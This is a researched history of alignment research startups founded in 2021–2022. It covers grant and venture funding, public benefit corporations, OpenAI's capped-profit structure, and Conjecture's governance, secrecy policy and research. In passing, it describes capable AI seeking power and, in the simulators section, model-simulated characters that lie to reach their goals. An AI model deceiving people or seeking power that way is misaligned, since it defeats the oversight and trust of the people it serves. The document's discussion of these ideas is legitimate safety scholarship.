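# For-profit alignment research startups founded in 2021–2022 and what became of them

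## How alignment research was funded in 2021, and what investors offered instead

In 2021 and 2022, several groups of researchers who wanted to make advanced artificial intelligence safe founded companies and sold shares in them to investors. Most earlier groups with that aim were charities or university centres funded by grants. The new companies included three small ones, Conjecture, Aligned AI and Encultured AI, and a far larger one, Anthropic, which former employees of the AI developer OpenAI founded in 2021. Understanding why the founders chose to form companies requires knowing what the research cost and what other funding was available at the time.

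Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, especially systems more capable than people. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, the legal scholar Weiss groups the worries behind this research into three problems. People may specify a system's goal badly. A very capable system may seek power and control, because these help with almost any goal. And a machine has no regard for human values unless somebody builds it in. Some alignment research is theory, which needs little more than a salary. Other research involves experiments on trained AI systems, such as studying what happens inside them when they produce an answer, and needs engineers and a lot of computing power.

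By 2021 many of these experiments concerned large language models, which are programs that predict how a text continues. A developer trains one by feeding it a huge amount of text and adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts well. Such a model can also answer questions, translate and write computer code, so one model can serve as the base for many products. The best-known example was OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020. Larger models performed better and cost more. In March 2019 OpenAI expected to spend billions of dollars on computing, staff and supercomputers in the coming years (OpenAI 2019). Developers kept most of the strongest models private, and outsiders could not examine their inner workings.

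### Jobs, university posts and grants

A researcher could take a job inside a large lab. In 2019, OpenAI had about 100 employees working on capabilities (what AI systems can do), safety and policy. Such a lab had models, engineers and computers, but its management set the direction. In adamShimi's *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (2022), a public question session, the alignment researcher Ethan Perez asked why Conjecture's founders had not joined an existing organisation. Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, answered that this would have meant compromising on their research plans.

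University researchers had more freedom but less equipment. ARM Fund's *Grants* lists $200,000 from outside the university for computing at a new alignment research group at Cambridge. Salaries were not guaranteed either. Chad DeChant, a final-year doctoral student at Columbia University, changed supervisors to work on AI agents that report their own actions accurately, but his new supervisor had no grant to support him. An outside fund paid $90,000 so that he could finish.

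That outside fund was the Long-Term Future Fund, where a handful of managers judged applications from individuals and small projects. Open Philanthropy, which was much larger, mostly gave away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Both funders had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Donors from this movement (EA funders) gave most of the grants for alignment research in these years.

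The grants were small, averaging roughly $60,000 across three 2021 reports from the Long-Term Future Fund. *May 2021* lists $1.4 million in spending for all of 2020, and 27 grants worth $1.65 million since November 2020. *July 2021* lists $982,469 for 18 grantees, and *December 2021* lists about $2.1 million for 34 over the rest of the year. Besides AI, the fund paid for work on pandemics, a campaign for voting reform and one student's biology degree.

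According to the same reports, hiring a software developer for twelve months to build a library of safer machine-learning algorithms cost $250,000, and six months of work by an experienced alignment researcher cost $90,000. The fund could support individuals but hardly a laboratory, since ten engineers at the developer's rate would have cost $2.5 million a year before any computing, more than the fund gave to all its grantees from August to December 2021.

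Many of the salary grants also lasted a year or less. Because the fund was a charity and had to stay within charitable purposes, it passed one $50,000 grant for open-ended research to a private donor. The fund itself depended on larger donors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave it $675,000, and its chair, Asya Bergal, did not expect small donations to be enough in future.

Adam Shimi, who hosted the Conjecture question session, had lived on this money. A $60,000 grant paid for a year of his independent alignment research. Bergal and colleagues report a further $17,355 later in 2021, when he was short of funds. By April 2022 he was at Conjecture, preparing to run a programme for new researchers.

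Open Philanthropy could make far larger grants. But Conjecture's founders wanted an eight-figure sum, and according to Leahy, grantmakers were not generally interested in giving that much to an unproven team.

### The FTX Future Fund, February to November 2022

For some months in 2022, the shortage seemed to be over. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had long said that he meant to give his fortune away, and at the end of February his foundation opened a new fund. FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) set out a plan to distribute at least $100 million that year and in principle up to $1 billion. Its areas of interest included the safe development of AI. The fund wanted projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year, a much larger scale than grants for six-month salaries.

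The fund also moved fast. People had three weeks to apply to its first open call. More than 1,700 did, and 69 of them received a total of $27 million. At the same time, the fund gave over 100 people their own budgets, from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and typically approved their proposals within 72 hours. By the middle of the year it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

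AI accounted for 76 of these and about $20 million, or 15% of the money. The average AI award was around $260,000, several times the Long-Term Future Fund's average and about the cost of employing one engineer for a year. Even so, researchers generally felt that funding was plentiful. In April, Perez asked Conjecture why it needed products or outside investors when donors such as FTX had abundant money. Leahy replied that the Future Fund had not existed when the company was starting out.

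FTX collapsed in November. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, writing that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor", according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. The fund had been open for less than nine months, and groups that had hired staff or made plans based on a promised grant had to find the money elsewhere.

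A safety group could sell shares and still depend on one rich person, so this does not quite make the case for investors over donors. Bankman-Fried's fortune had gone into shares as well as donations. He led a $580 million investment in Anthropic in April 2022.

### Rounds, dilution and votes

Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies, expecting most of them to fail and a few to grow very large. The few successes have to pay for all the failures, as Weiss explains. Venture capitalists therefore have little reason to fund a company that can at best become a modest success.

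Investors offered much larger sums than grantmakers did. Weiss cites figures from the financial data company Carta showing that the median "Series A", usually a startup's first large sale of shares, raised $11 million in the second quarter of 2021. That is more than twice the grant total in the Long-Term Future Fund's three reports for 2021.

A startup raises money in rounds. In each one, it creates new shares and sells them at a price it negotiates with investors. Existing owners keep their shares but own a smaller fraction of the company, which is called dilution. When the cash runs low, often after a year or two, the company has to raise more, and investors look at what it has achieved since the last round: working technology, users, revenue. If they like what they see, the share price rises and the company can sell a smaller stake for the same money. Otherwise it must sell shares at a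 low price, cut its costs or close. An alignment company therefore has to produce something that investors recognise as progress every year or two, and a better understanding of a safety problem may not count.

Investors also get a say in how the company is run. The investor who leads a major round usually gets a seat on the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and approves large decisions. Founders tend to control the board at first and later share it equally with investors, often with a neutral director to break ties. In later rounds investors sometimes gain a majority. Even before control shifts, investors can commonly veto important decisions. They also usually buy preferred shares, which let them take their money back first if the company sells for a disappointing price. For example, if investors paid $10 million for 20% of a company that later sold for $30 million,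 they would take back their $10 million, because 20% of the sale price would be only $6 million. If the company sold for $100 million, they would convert to ordinary shares and take $20 million.

In an illustrative example, the founders begin with all 8 million shares. In the first round the company issues 2 million new shares, which is 20% of the new total of 10 million. In the second it issues 2.5 million, again 20% of the new total. The founders still have 8 million shares, but these are now 64% of the 12.5 million total (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64). The first investors' stake has also fallen, from 20% to 16%. The table continues the example for two more rounds and adds a variant in which founders' shares have ten votes each and investors' shares have one.

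| Rounds completed | Founders' part of the shares | Founders' votes, one per share | Founders' votes, ten per founder share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 98% |
| 2 | 64% | 64% | 95% |
| 3 | 51% | 51% | 91% |
| 4 | 41% | 41% | 87% |

The founders lose their majority in the fourth round if every share carries one vote, but if their own shares carry ten votes each, they keep it until their stake falls to one eleventh of the company, about 9%. In practice, dilution is faster than this because companies also set aside shares for employees.

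Founders can therefore negotiate for control, meaning enough votes and board seats to overrule investors, and keep it for a long time. But investors' vetoes apply however many votes the founders hold. Weiss also notes that whoever supplies the money or computing a company cannot do without has informal power over it, whatever the voting rules.

### The public benefit corporation

Founders who keep control may still wonder whether the law allows them to put safety ahead of returns. Most US startups are incorporated in Delaware, where directors of an ordinary corporation may consider other people's interests only to the extent that doing so also benefits shareholders financially. Since 2013, Delaware has also allowed companies to form as public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies that name one or more public benefits in their founding documents.

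The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit the company has named. It does not require them to put the mission first, so directors who weigh all three and then choose the more profitable course have normally complied.

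Enforcement is weak. The people the company means to benefit cannot sue. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of a private company can sue over the balancing duty. The directors win if they were informed, had no personal interest in the decision and did not decide something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The company must report on its public benefit every two years, but only to its shareholders. In 2020 Delaware also made it easier to give up this legal status by dropping the requirement for a special majority of shareholders. The statute does not give founders extra votes or reserve any of the budget for research.

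The public benefit corporation (PBC) was also rather untested in 2021. Between 2013 and 2019, PBCs received 707 investments, mostly from venture capitalists and other typical startup investors, while venture capitalists made about 50,000 investments overall. PBCs have since become mainstream, but courts have still rarely ruled on their directors' duties, as Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* notes.

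No court had ruled on what directors owe shareholders when control of a public benefit corporation (PBC) changes hands until 29 July 2026. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) describes the case. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, had sold shares at $15.50 in July 2021. After it failed to raise more money in late 2024, two existing lenders provided emergency finance in return for the right to convert their loans into shares at $2.25, which would raise their holding from about 25% to about 85%. Other shareholders sued the directors who had approved the deal. The court dismissed the case and held that PBC directors, unlike those of an ordinary company, do not have to seek the best price for shareholders when they sell control.

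The directors of a safety company that is a PBC could turn down the highest bidder because they thought that bidder careless. But PBC status did not keep MPower's existing owners in charge once the cash ran out. Weiss doubts that the form adds much, since directors of ordinary startups already have wide discretion and investors hardly ever sue them.

### OpenAI's capped-profit company

OpenAI was a prominent precedent for the founders of 2021. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges from donors, but it did not receive all of that money. The investor Vinod Khosla told Lazarus (2026), in *OpenAI's original VC bet*, that Elon Musk had balked at paying a promised $1 billion and insisted on control. In March 2019 OpenAI created a company, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money, and Khosla's firm was among the first to invest.

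OpenAI described the new company as "capped-profit". Investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. The multiple was 100 for the first investors. TechCrunch calculated at the time that a $10 million investment would reach the cap at $1 billion. Critics thought the cap was too generous to restrain anyone.

The nonprofit's board governed the company, and only a minority of its members could hold a financial stake. Members with a stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed an agreement that the mission came first, even if that meant losing their money.

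At the launch OpenAI planned to work only on new AI technology, not on commercial products. By July it had made Microsoft its preferred partner for commercialising that technology. Co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that there was no contradiction, because OpenAI could license its work but did not have to. Microsoft had reportedly committed more than $13 billion by 2024.

A founder in 2021 could see that OpenAI's capped-profit structure had raised far more money than donations had, but not whether the structure would last. In 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. The terms required it to remove a profit cap within two years, according to a Reuters report cited by Weiss. In 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI would remove the caps on investors' returns. That October, OpenAI completed its conversion into a PBC with conventional shares, and the nonprofit kept formal control.

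### What founders hoped for and what worried their critics

A startup could raise enough in a single round to pay for a team and computing beyond the reach of most grants. Founders who kept control would not answer to a grantmaker or to the management of a large lab. Selling safety methods as working products might also lead other firms to adopt them more readily.

One worry was product pressure, where a company's need for revenue or its next investment pulls staff and attention from research to products. The other was capability spillover, where a safety group's work makes AI more powerful or speeds up its development.

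## Conjecture: why its founders took venture capital

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour announced Conjecture, an alignment research company in London, on Friday 8 April 2022. Over the weekend they answered questions about it on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers discuss their work. Several questions were about the pressure to build products and the risk that the company's research would also advance AI capabilities. Leahy, the chief executive, wrote most of the answers.

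### The founders and their investors

Leahy and Black came from EleutherAI, an online collective that trained large language models and released them for free. EleutherAI dates its founding to July 2020, when the two of them and Leo Gao opened a Discord server. Members mostly contributed in their spare time, and Leahy had a day job for most of that time. In early 2022 the group released its largest model yet, GPT-NeoX-20B, which had 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Black described a year of chip shortages, technical trials and tedious debugging in his announcement of the model.

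Volunteers could evidently train a large model, but the founders wanted something more tightly organised. According to Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), alignment research needs coordinated organisations, and this was a major reason for starting Conjecture instead of just getting EleutherAI more computing power. EleutherAI later recorded that Conjecture was one of three organisations founded by its departing members. Alfour came from cryptocurrency, where he had run Marigold, a company with more than 30 staff that developed the software behind the currency Tezos.

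Conjecture (2022) named seven of its investors in the announcement:

- Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the code-hosting company GitHub
- Daniel Gross, an investor who had co-founded a programme for new startups
- Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe
- Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of Tezos
- Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had helped to found OpenAI
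- Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX

Conjecture raised roughly $10 million in 2022, mostly from investors.

The founders planned three lines of research. The first was a theory of language models as simulators, which imitate many different writers and characters and need not have goals of their own. The second was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, with methods that would still work on models with many billions of parameters. For example, researchers might find where a model stores a particular fact and edit it. The third was a history of alignment research that would look for ideas the field had dropped too early.

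The interpretability work was the expensive part because Conjecture wanted to train its own large models. Leahy said in adamShimi's question session that this would let researchers control their experiments. For example, they could train a model at several sizes and check whether a safety method still worked at the larger ones. Some behaviour might also appear only in models nearly as strong as the best available, most of which were private.

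### Why investors instead of grants

The founders were in a hurry. They thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, might arrive soon and would probably come from existing methods. Leahy wrote that they might well have chosen another route if they had expected more time and if venture capital had come with more conditions.

Conjecture's founders looked beyond grantmakers partly because they wanted an eight-figure sum and partly because of the conditions on grants. Leahy found that grantmakers set more hurdles and imposed far more conditions than the investors he met. Some of the founders had expected the opposite.

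Leahy gave no examples of these strings, so the comparison is hard to check. Timing may explain part of the difference, since a grantmaker usually sets its conditions before paying, while an investor may ask little of a company with no product, then a great deal when the company needs its next round. Leahy was describing his first experience of investors, in a market that favoured founders, and he acknowledged that his reasoning depended on "the current state of the market".

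Beyond the first round, he wanted Conjecture to be able, within five years, to turn a billion dollars into many teams of three to ten people, each pursuing a different approach to alignment. At $250,000 a year, the cost of one software developer on a Long-Term Future Fund grant, a billion dollars would employ 4,000 people for a year, or 400 teams of ten, before computing costs. The argument for so many teams was that nobody knew which approach would work.

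Leahy expected a shortage of talented people to limit Conjecture much more than anything else. This is slightly at odds with choosing a corporate form to get money, though the company also planned to train people. Adam Shimi's programme would help newcomers develop their own research directions, and Leahy promised to keep it entirely separate from the profit-making side.

The founders were also drawn to venture capital because they wanted to keep control of the company. They argued that the more investors Conjecture appealed to, the more easily it could choose ones who supported its mission, and that it could then offer researchers the security to develop an idea over several years. Leahy thought venture capital was the most likely way to get a billion dollars quickly while giving up the least control.

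Leahy did not treat being a company as a matter of principle. He wrote that if Open Philanthropy and FTX offered Conjecture a contract worth $200 million a year for alignment work, this would of course change the strategy. No such contract was in sight, and the sum was about ten times what the FTX Future Fund had awarded for AI by the middle of that year. He was also open to donations, and when a reader offered between $100,000 and $1 million for AI safety work, he asked to continue the conversation in private.

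### Products built on the company's own models

In April 2022 the founders had not yet chosen a product. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, they mentioned paid access to useful models, tools for examining models, and complete software services as possibilities. They planned to spend the first few months on models and infrastructure, then prototype several paid online services, test them and develop the most popular ones.

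Leahy thought existing language models had already made so many products possible that a company could profit without improving the models at all. In his words, "the economic opportunities are falling from the sky like candy". He therefore did not expect to have to steer the research towards anything saleable.

Ethan Perez, the alignment researcher who had asked about donors, also pointed out that products take a lot of resources to build and maintain. Leahy answered that separate teams would build them. Machine-learning engineers would train the models, and product developers would use these models through an internal interface, without needing the engineers' help for each new product. He expected the products to earn much more than Conjecture would otherwise have had, so research would benefit overall. Another reader, Chris Leong, asked what percentage of staff would work on products and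 what percentage on safety. Leahy referred him to the same answer and gave no figures.

The arrangement could keep researchers from spending their days on customers' requests, but it could not fully separate research from commercial work. Both would depend on the same models and the engineers who trained them. If customers wanted a faster model while researchers wanted one trained in an unusual way, the company would have to decide which came first. Both would also draw on the same money, and if it ran short, the company might have to prioritize work that brought in revenue.

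Evan Murphy asked how long the investors would wait for a profit. Leahy replied that they wanted progress more than profitability. He said that AI was changing so fast that it was too early to settle on one product, even from the investors' point of view. This gave Conjecture some freedom at the start.

### Would another company speed up the race?

Perez's remaining objection was that profitable products are especially likely to intensify race dynamics, the competition that pushes AI developers to move faster and take less care. Leahy disagreed, writing that competition to build the most capable models was fierce and that Conjecture had no interest in joining it. He said the company would compete on how quickly it could build and test product ideas, using models that kept up with the field without leading it. He saw room for many more companies to do the same and make large profits.

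This answer has two problems. Keeping up with a fast-moving field means training stronger models every year, so the company would need more and more computing power even if it never took the lead. And if many more companies followed the strategy successfully, their profits would attract more investment in language models, some of it to developers with no wish to hold back, so a company could add to the race without ever building the strongest model.

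A commenter, Ofer, objected to Conjecture's website describing it as an "artificial general intelligence company" dedicated to making AGI safe, and asked how it would prove to other AGI companies that it was not competing with them. The worry is that rivals may speed up if they believe a new company is trying to win, whatever its founders intend.

Leahy replied that the wording was overzealous and that the company would change it. He had no concrete proposal for signalling restraint beyond stating it publicly and acting consistently, and he invited readers to suggest something better. Conjecture kept its research private by default, which made restraint harder to signal because rivals had to trust what the company said about its work.

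Ofer also asked whether most of the AI safety community approved of the new company. Leahy wrote that the founders had discussed their plans for close to a year with many alignment researchers, effective altruists and funders. Many had reacted well at first, especially to the interpretability work. Others had concerns about the for-profit structure, the research directions and the founders' history with EleutherAI. Leahy regarded approval as a useful signal but thought a group pursuing only popular ideas would add little. He said he would take it seriously if a large part of the community thought the work was dangerous.

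Perez also worried that another organisation would make it harder for alignment researchers to talk to one another, particularly if it did not publish by default. Leahy answered that Conjecture wanted close contact with other groups and was already approaching them, and that all the safety organisations it had spoken to were interested.

### Votes, the board and what would bind the founders

A commenter using the name Chinese Room asked what would guarantee that Conjecture used the immense power of an AGI for everyone's benefit if it became the first to build one that did what its makers wanted.

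Leahy first answered that the world would be extremely lucky to face that problem. He thought it mattered much less whether the owner of an aligned AGI was selfish or altruistic than whether the AGI was aligned at all. He conceded that he could offer no guarantee. If there were a way to bind himself irrevocably and publicly to humanity's interests, he would use it "in a heartbeat", but he considered most such attempts security theatre. He could only point to his past conduct and pledge to remain in control of Conjecture.

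Chinese Room was confident in Leahy as he was in 2022 but less confident about how he might behave after decades or centuries with such power. Ofer asked whether the other founders would make the same pledge if it were needed to keep a majority of votes, and whether Leahy could hand his control to someone else. Neither received an answer in the session adamShimi hosted.

The founders had a stronger answer to the risk of investors taking over. They held a supermajority of the voting shares and full control of the board, and they had told investors that they never wanted to give up control, even if the company went public. Investors reportedly owned around a third of the company by 2023. In a reply under *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, Leahy explained that the board had only one seat, which he held. If the board grew, he would have three votes, so it would take four other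 directors to outvote him. The founders' voting shares also protected them, since shareholders normally elect directors.

The founders could use these votes to stop investors from replacing Leahy, selling the company over his objection or ordering it to drop research for a product, but they could not make anyone invest again when the money ran low.

The votes also did nothing to restrain the founders. The board had only one member, so no other director could question the chief executive's decisions or dismiss him. When a reader asked whether shareholders could sue if Conjecture acted against their financial interests, the reply covered only voting control. The founders did not describe any legal commitment to safety, even one as weak as a public benefit corporation's.

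### Keeping research secret by default

The founders relied mainly on non-disclosure to keep their alignment research from advancing AI capabilities. They thought that serious alignment work on language models was almost certain to produce ideas for making AI more powerful. A model that does what its users want is also more useful, and someone studying how a network works may notice a way to train it more efficiently. Researchers call such findings infohazards, meaning information that can do harm if it spreads.

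Readers noticed the contrast with EleutherAI, which had published its models. Leahy denied that EleutherAI had ever released everything. He had supported releasing certain models because he thought the main danger was the knowledge that large language models were possible and kept improving with size, and that was already public. He also thought access to the models would help researchers outside the big companies more than it would speed up AI progress. But an open community had found it hard to keep risky ideas from spreading. Conjecture would keep its work secret by default and decide case by case what to publish, since nobody can take information back.

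On 29 July 2022, Conjecture published its detailed rules for sharing information about its projects, which it classed as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project. Staff could discuss a private project within named groups, such as Conjecture and one other safety organisation, and a public project with anyone. Any new technical or conceptual project that could conceivably make AI more capable was normally supposed to start as secret. Employees could not reveal that Conjecture was interested in a published technique for faster training, because this might draw attention to the technique.

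The company kept secrets from its own staff because each additional person who knew a secret made a leak more likely. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, and they act independently, the chance that all 30 do so is about 21% (0.95^30). At 99% each, it is about 74%.

Publication required every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders to agree. In July Conjecture was still recruiting these outsiders, and gave as examples Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's best-known researchers, along with Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth. Shared rules could also help with Perez's worry about divided organisations, since two groups that trusted each other to keep secrets could talk more freely.

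Conjecture designed these rules to prevent leaks, especially accidental ones, such as an excited researcher posting a training trick on a forum before anyone had thought about the consequences. It left protection from spies to later policies. The rules limited who could learn of a discovery but not how the company used it, so Conjecture could keep a faster training method secret and still use it to build stronger models.

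The rules also gave Leahy, as "infohazard coordinator", access to every secret and private project, while other employees were not supposed to know even how many secret projects existed. An intentional leak meant dismissal, and Leahy decided whether a leak was intentional. If he was the suspect, Alfour would decide, possibly with outside help. Few employees could have told whether the company as a whole was doing more for safety or for capabilities, and outsiders had even less information.

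The founders promised a looser form of outside review for products, in which they would ask many researchers about a product's risks before releasing it. Reviewers might spot a danger the company had missed, and ignoring a clear warning from respected colleagues would have damaged its reputation. But the founders did not promise to follow the advice or give anyone a veto. The review would come after Conjecture had trained the model and paid for the product's development, when holding back would cost the most. They made no similar promise about the decision to train a larger model.

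All these safeguards depended on the founders. They controlled the votes, wrote the secrecy rules and could revise them at a quarterly review, and chose whom to consult and whether to listen. Leahy did keep formal control. Endole's *Conjecture Ltd*, a summary of company-register data from January 2026, lists him as the only director and the only "person with significant control", a British legal term that usually means someone with more than a quarter of the shares or votes.

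## Conjecture: research, products and closure, 2022–2026

Conjecture had four employees in late 2021 and at least 22 by June 2023, most of whom had joined in 2022. If each cost $250,000 a year, as the software developer on the Long-Term Future Fund grant did, 22 people would have cost $5.5 million a year. The roughly $10 million that Conjecture raised in 2022 would have lasted less than two years, even without spending on computing. London salaries were probably lower, but the company would still have needed another funding round or revenue soon.

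### The first eight months

In November 2022 Conjecture published a frank review, *Conjecture: a retrospective after 8 months of work*. A small engineering team had built software for running large language models and studying their inner workings. The company considered it comparable to the software at many large industry laboratories. Researchers used it for experiments, and product developers could use it too.

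Conjecture had also become the fiscal sponsor of two training programmes in London, handling their money and paperwork. The programmes were MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors, and ARENA, which teaches them engineering skills.

Adam Shimi's incubator, Refine, took in five people and asked each to develop a research agenda radically different from the existing ones. Most said afterwards that they had mainly learned more about the field and why alignment is hard. Conjecture concluded that Refine had fallen short of its goal and planned no second group, and Shimi moved on to other projects. Leahy's hope of funding many small teams with a billion dollars, each with its own approach, assumed that newcomers with time and money would find new approaches. The pilot did not support that assumption, though five people are a small sample.

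### Simulators and polytopes

In September 2022, janus, a pseudonym shared by two Conjecture researchers, published the essay *Simulators*, which set out the first of the company's planned lines of research. A language model continuing a physics lecture has to write in the lecturer's manner, and one continuing a transcript of a quarrel has to supply both sides. Janus called the model a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra.

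Earlier writing on AI risk often pictured a machine pursuing one goal. According to janus, a character simulated by a model may have goals and may lie to reach them, but the model itself need not share those goals. It will produce a character with opposite goals if the prompt changes, so a researcher who tests it with a single prompt learns about only one of the characters it can produce.

The essay was popular and gave newcomers a useful vocabulary, but it reported no experiment that could have proved the idea wrong. Its most speculative suggestion was that a large enough model playing a superintelligent AI would actually be superintelligent. Critics replied that janus had offered neither a rigorous argument nor evidence for this.

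Sid Black, the interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey and several colleagues worked on the separate problem of interpreting a network's neurons, the simple units that add up numbers from other units and pass on a result. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars, so researchers learn little from knowing that one is active.

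Conjecture's "polytope lens" describes a neural network by dividing its possible inputs into regions. In many networks, a neuron computes a sum from its inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a network has one input, x, and adds the outputs of two neurons. The first neuron outputs x when x is above 0, and the second outputs x − 1 when x is above 1. The network's output is then 0 when x is below 0, x when x is between 0 and 1, and x + (x − 1), or 2x − 1, when x is above 1. Each region has its own simple formula. With many inputs, the regions are many-sided shapes called polytopes, each with its own pattern of neurons switched on and off.

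The researchers found less polysemanticity when they sorted a network's activity by polytope than when they looked at single neurons. But there are a great many polytopes, since a hundred neurons allow up to 2^100 on-off patterns (about 10^30), although a real network uses only some of them. Researchers would have to group the polytopes somehow, and it was unclear from the paper what new things they could then do. In its retrospective, Conjecture called the work's practical usefulness negligible.

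### Sparse autoencoders

In December 2022 Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published an interim report on another way to deal with polysemantic neurons. They started from the superposition hypothesis, that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern of activity across many neurons. The patterns overlap, but they interfere little with each other as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

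To separate the patterns, the researchers trained a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder. It takes the list of neuron activities, x, and converts it into a longer list of "features", f, from which it tries to rebuild the original. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make this quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

Here x̂ is the rebuilt list, so the first part measures the error. The second part grows with the number and strength of the active features, and the researchers choose its weight, λ. The autoencoder therefore has to rebuild each list from few features, which favours features that each stand for one thing. If a neuron responds to both French text and computer code, a good autoencoder should find one feature for French and another for code.

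The three researchers first tried the method on artificial data they had built from known features, and it recovered those features. Their results on a small language model were much less clear.

Other groups soon took the method further. In September 2023 Hoagy Cunningham, Sharkey and others reported that autoencoders trained on small public language models produced features easier to interpret than those from other methods. A few weeks later Anthropic split the 512 neurons in one layer of a tiny model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language. By May 2024 it had extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. When its researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every conversation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also trained large autoencoders that year.

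In *Intellectual Progress in 2025* (2026), Millidge wrote that while at Conjecture he had "helped start the SAE [sparse autoencoder] boom". "Helped" is fair, since the mathematics came from older work in neuroscience and signal processing, and Anthropic had suggested a similar approach in September 2022.

Interest in autoencoders later declined. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simpler methods were better at detecting harmful requests, and it made autoencoders a lower priority. Even so, Conjecture's work on autoencoders is the clearest case of its investors paying for safety research that the largest developers then used.

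### The company's own verdict

The retrospective appeared about three weeks before the autoencoder report. In it, Connor Leahy, Black, Gabriel Alfour and their colleague Chris Scammell wrote that most of Conjecture's efforts "have not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". They were looking for methods that plainly worked and had not found any.

Conjecture thought it had polished the polytope paper and the simulators essay for too many months. Experienced researchers had not found the essay helpful because they already had their own ways of thinking about language models. The company's work on the history and philosophy of alignment had described the hard part of the problem without solving any of it. Several organisations had praised the secrecy policy, but none had publicly adopted anything like it, and Conjecture knew of only one that had done so privately.

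The company therefore switched to short research sprints and quicker publication. Its interpretability team said it had learned more in the previous two months than in the first six. Quicker publication also meant more mistakes. A November post attributed one OpenAI model's less varied answers to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards answers people prefer. The post soon needed a correction because OpenAI had trained that model differently. But the autoencoder report, Conjecture's most influential research, was also a rough interim result, and polishing it first, as the company used to, might have delayed it by months.

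Commenting on the Alignment Forum copy of the retrospective by Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022), Ben Pace appreciated that they had distinguished releasing work they liked from making progress on alignment. Investors may have found this honesty less reassuring, because Conjecture needed more money and had just told the public that its first $10 million had produced no real advance.

### Raising money from the effective altruism movement

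Conjecture's founders had chosen venture capital partly to avoid grantmakers' conditions, but they spent much of 2022 courting the established funders of alignment research. This took far more of the senior staff's time than they had expected. For a few months they also shaped the research to be easy for funders to understand. This slowed the research down, and they thought it was partly why they had polished their work too much.

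In August 2022 Conjecture discussed its strategy in a shared chat channel with the FTX Future Fund's team and about 15 regrantors, people the fund had given their own grant budgets. Conjecture's leaders later described this as a deeper audit than almost any other organisation in the field had been through.

Conjecture was trying to raise a Series B, a second large sale of shares, from investors sympathetic to effective altruism so that it could work mainly as an alignment research organisation. The attempt largely failed. Some prominent funders in the movement gave nothing, and Conjecture raised far less than it had asked for. FTX's collapse in November removed a possible source of money and bankrupted one of Conjecture's existing investors.

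The founders held a majority of the votes, so no investor could order them to change the research. They changed it anyway to appeal to people who owned no part of the company but might fund its next stage. Control over the board could not protect the research from this kind of influence, which charities that depend on grants also face.

The leaders concluded that they should have started on products earlier and spent more time on venture capitalists. By November they had a small product team and a separate brand for it, Lemma Labs. The team planned to build many demonstrations quickly, let outsiders test them and develop the ones people liked. Conjecture repeated its promise not to build models beyond the state of the art for these products, and said the work would not take resources from research.

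### Cognitive emulation

Short of money, the company also gave up the idea of running several research programmes at once. In its retrospective, it said it would focus more sharply on one agenda, which Leahy and Alfour published in February 2023 under the name "cognitive emulation".

Conjecture proposed to build AI systems that reason as people do, so that people could follow the reasoning and know its limits in advance. Such a system would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess", according to *What is Conjecture's research agenda?* A strong chess program may examine millions of positions a second and choose a move that no grandmaster can explain, while a person looks at a few promising moves and thinks about an exposed king or a weak pawn. A system that played like a person might lose to such a program, but its owner could check the reasons for each move and would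 have some idea of what the system could not do.

Leahy and Alfour wanted the same property for science, programming and other work. Longterm Wiki describes the central idea as building "predictably boundable" systems instead of trying to align artificial general intelligence directly. Leahy and Alfour saw this as a simpler intermediate step because they believed no existing safety technique would keep working as models grew.

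The proposal resembled process-based supervision, an older idea in which developers train a system on whether each step of its work is sound, as well as or instead of whether the final answer is right. Under both approaches, a system can write down sensible steps while something else determines its answer. Limiting what each component can do also doesn't guarantee a limit on the whole system, because thousands of components that each reason like a competent person could, working together at a computer's speed, do things that no person can. An engineer would need a way to measure what the combined system could do.

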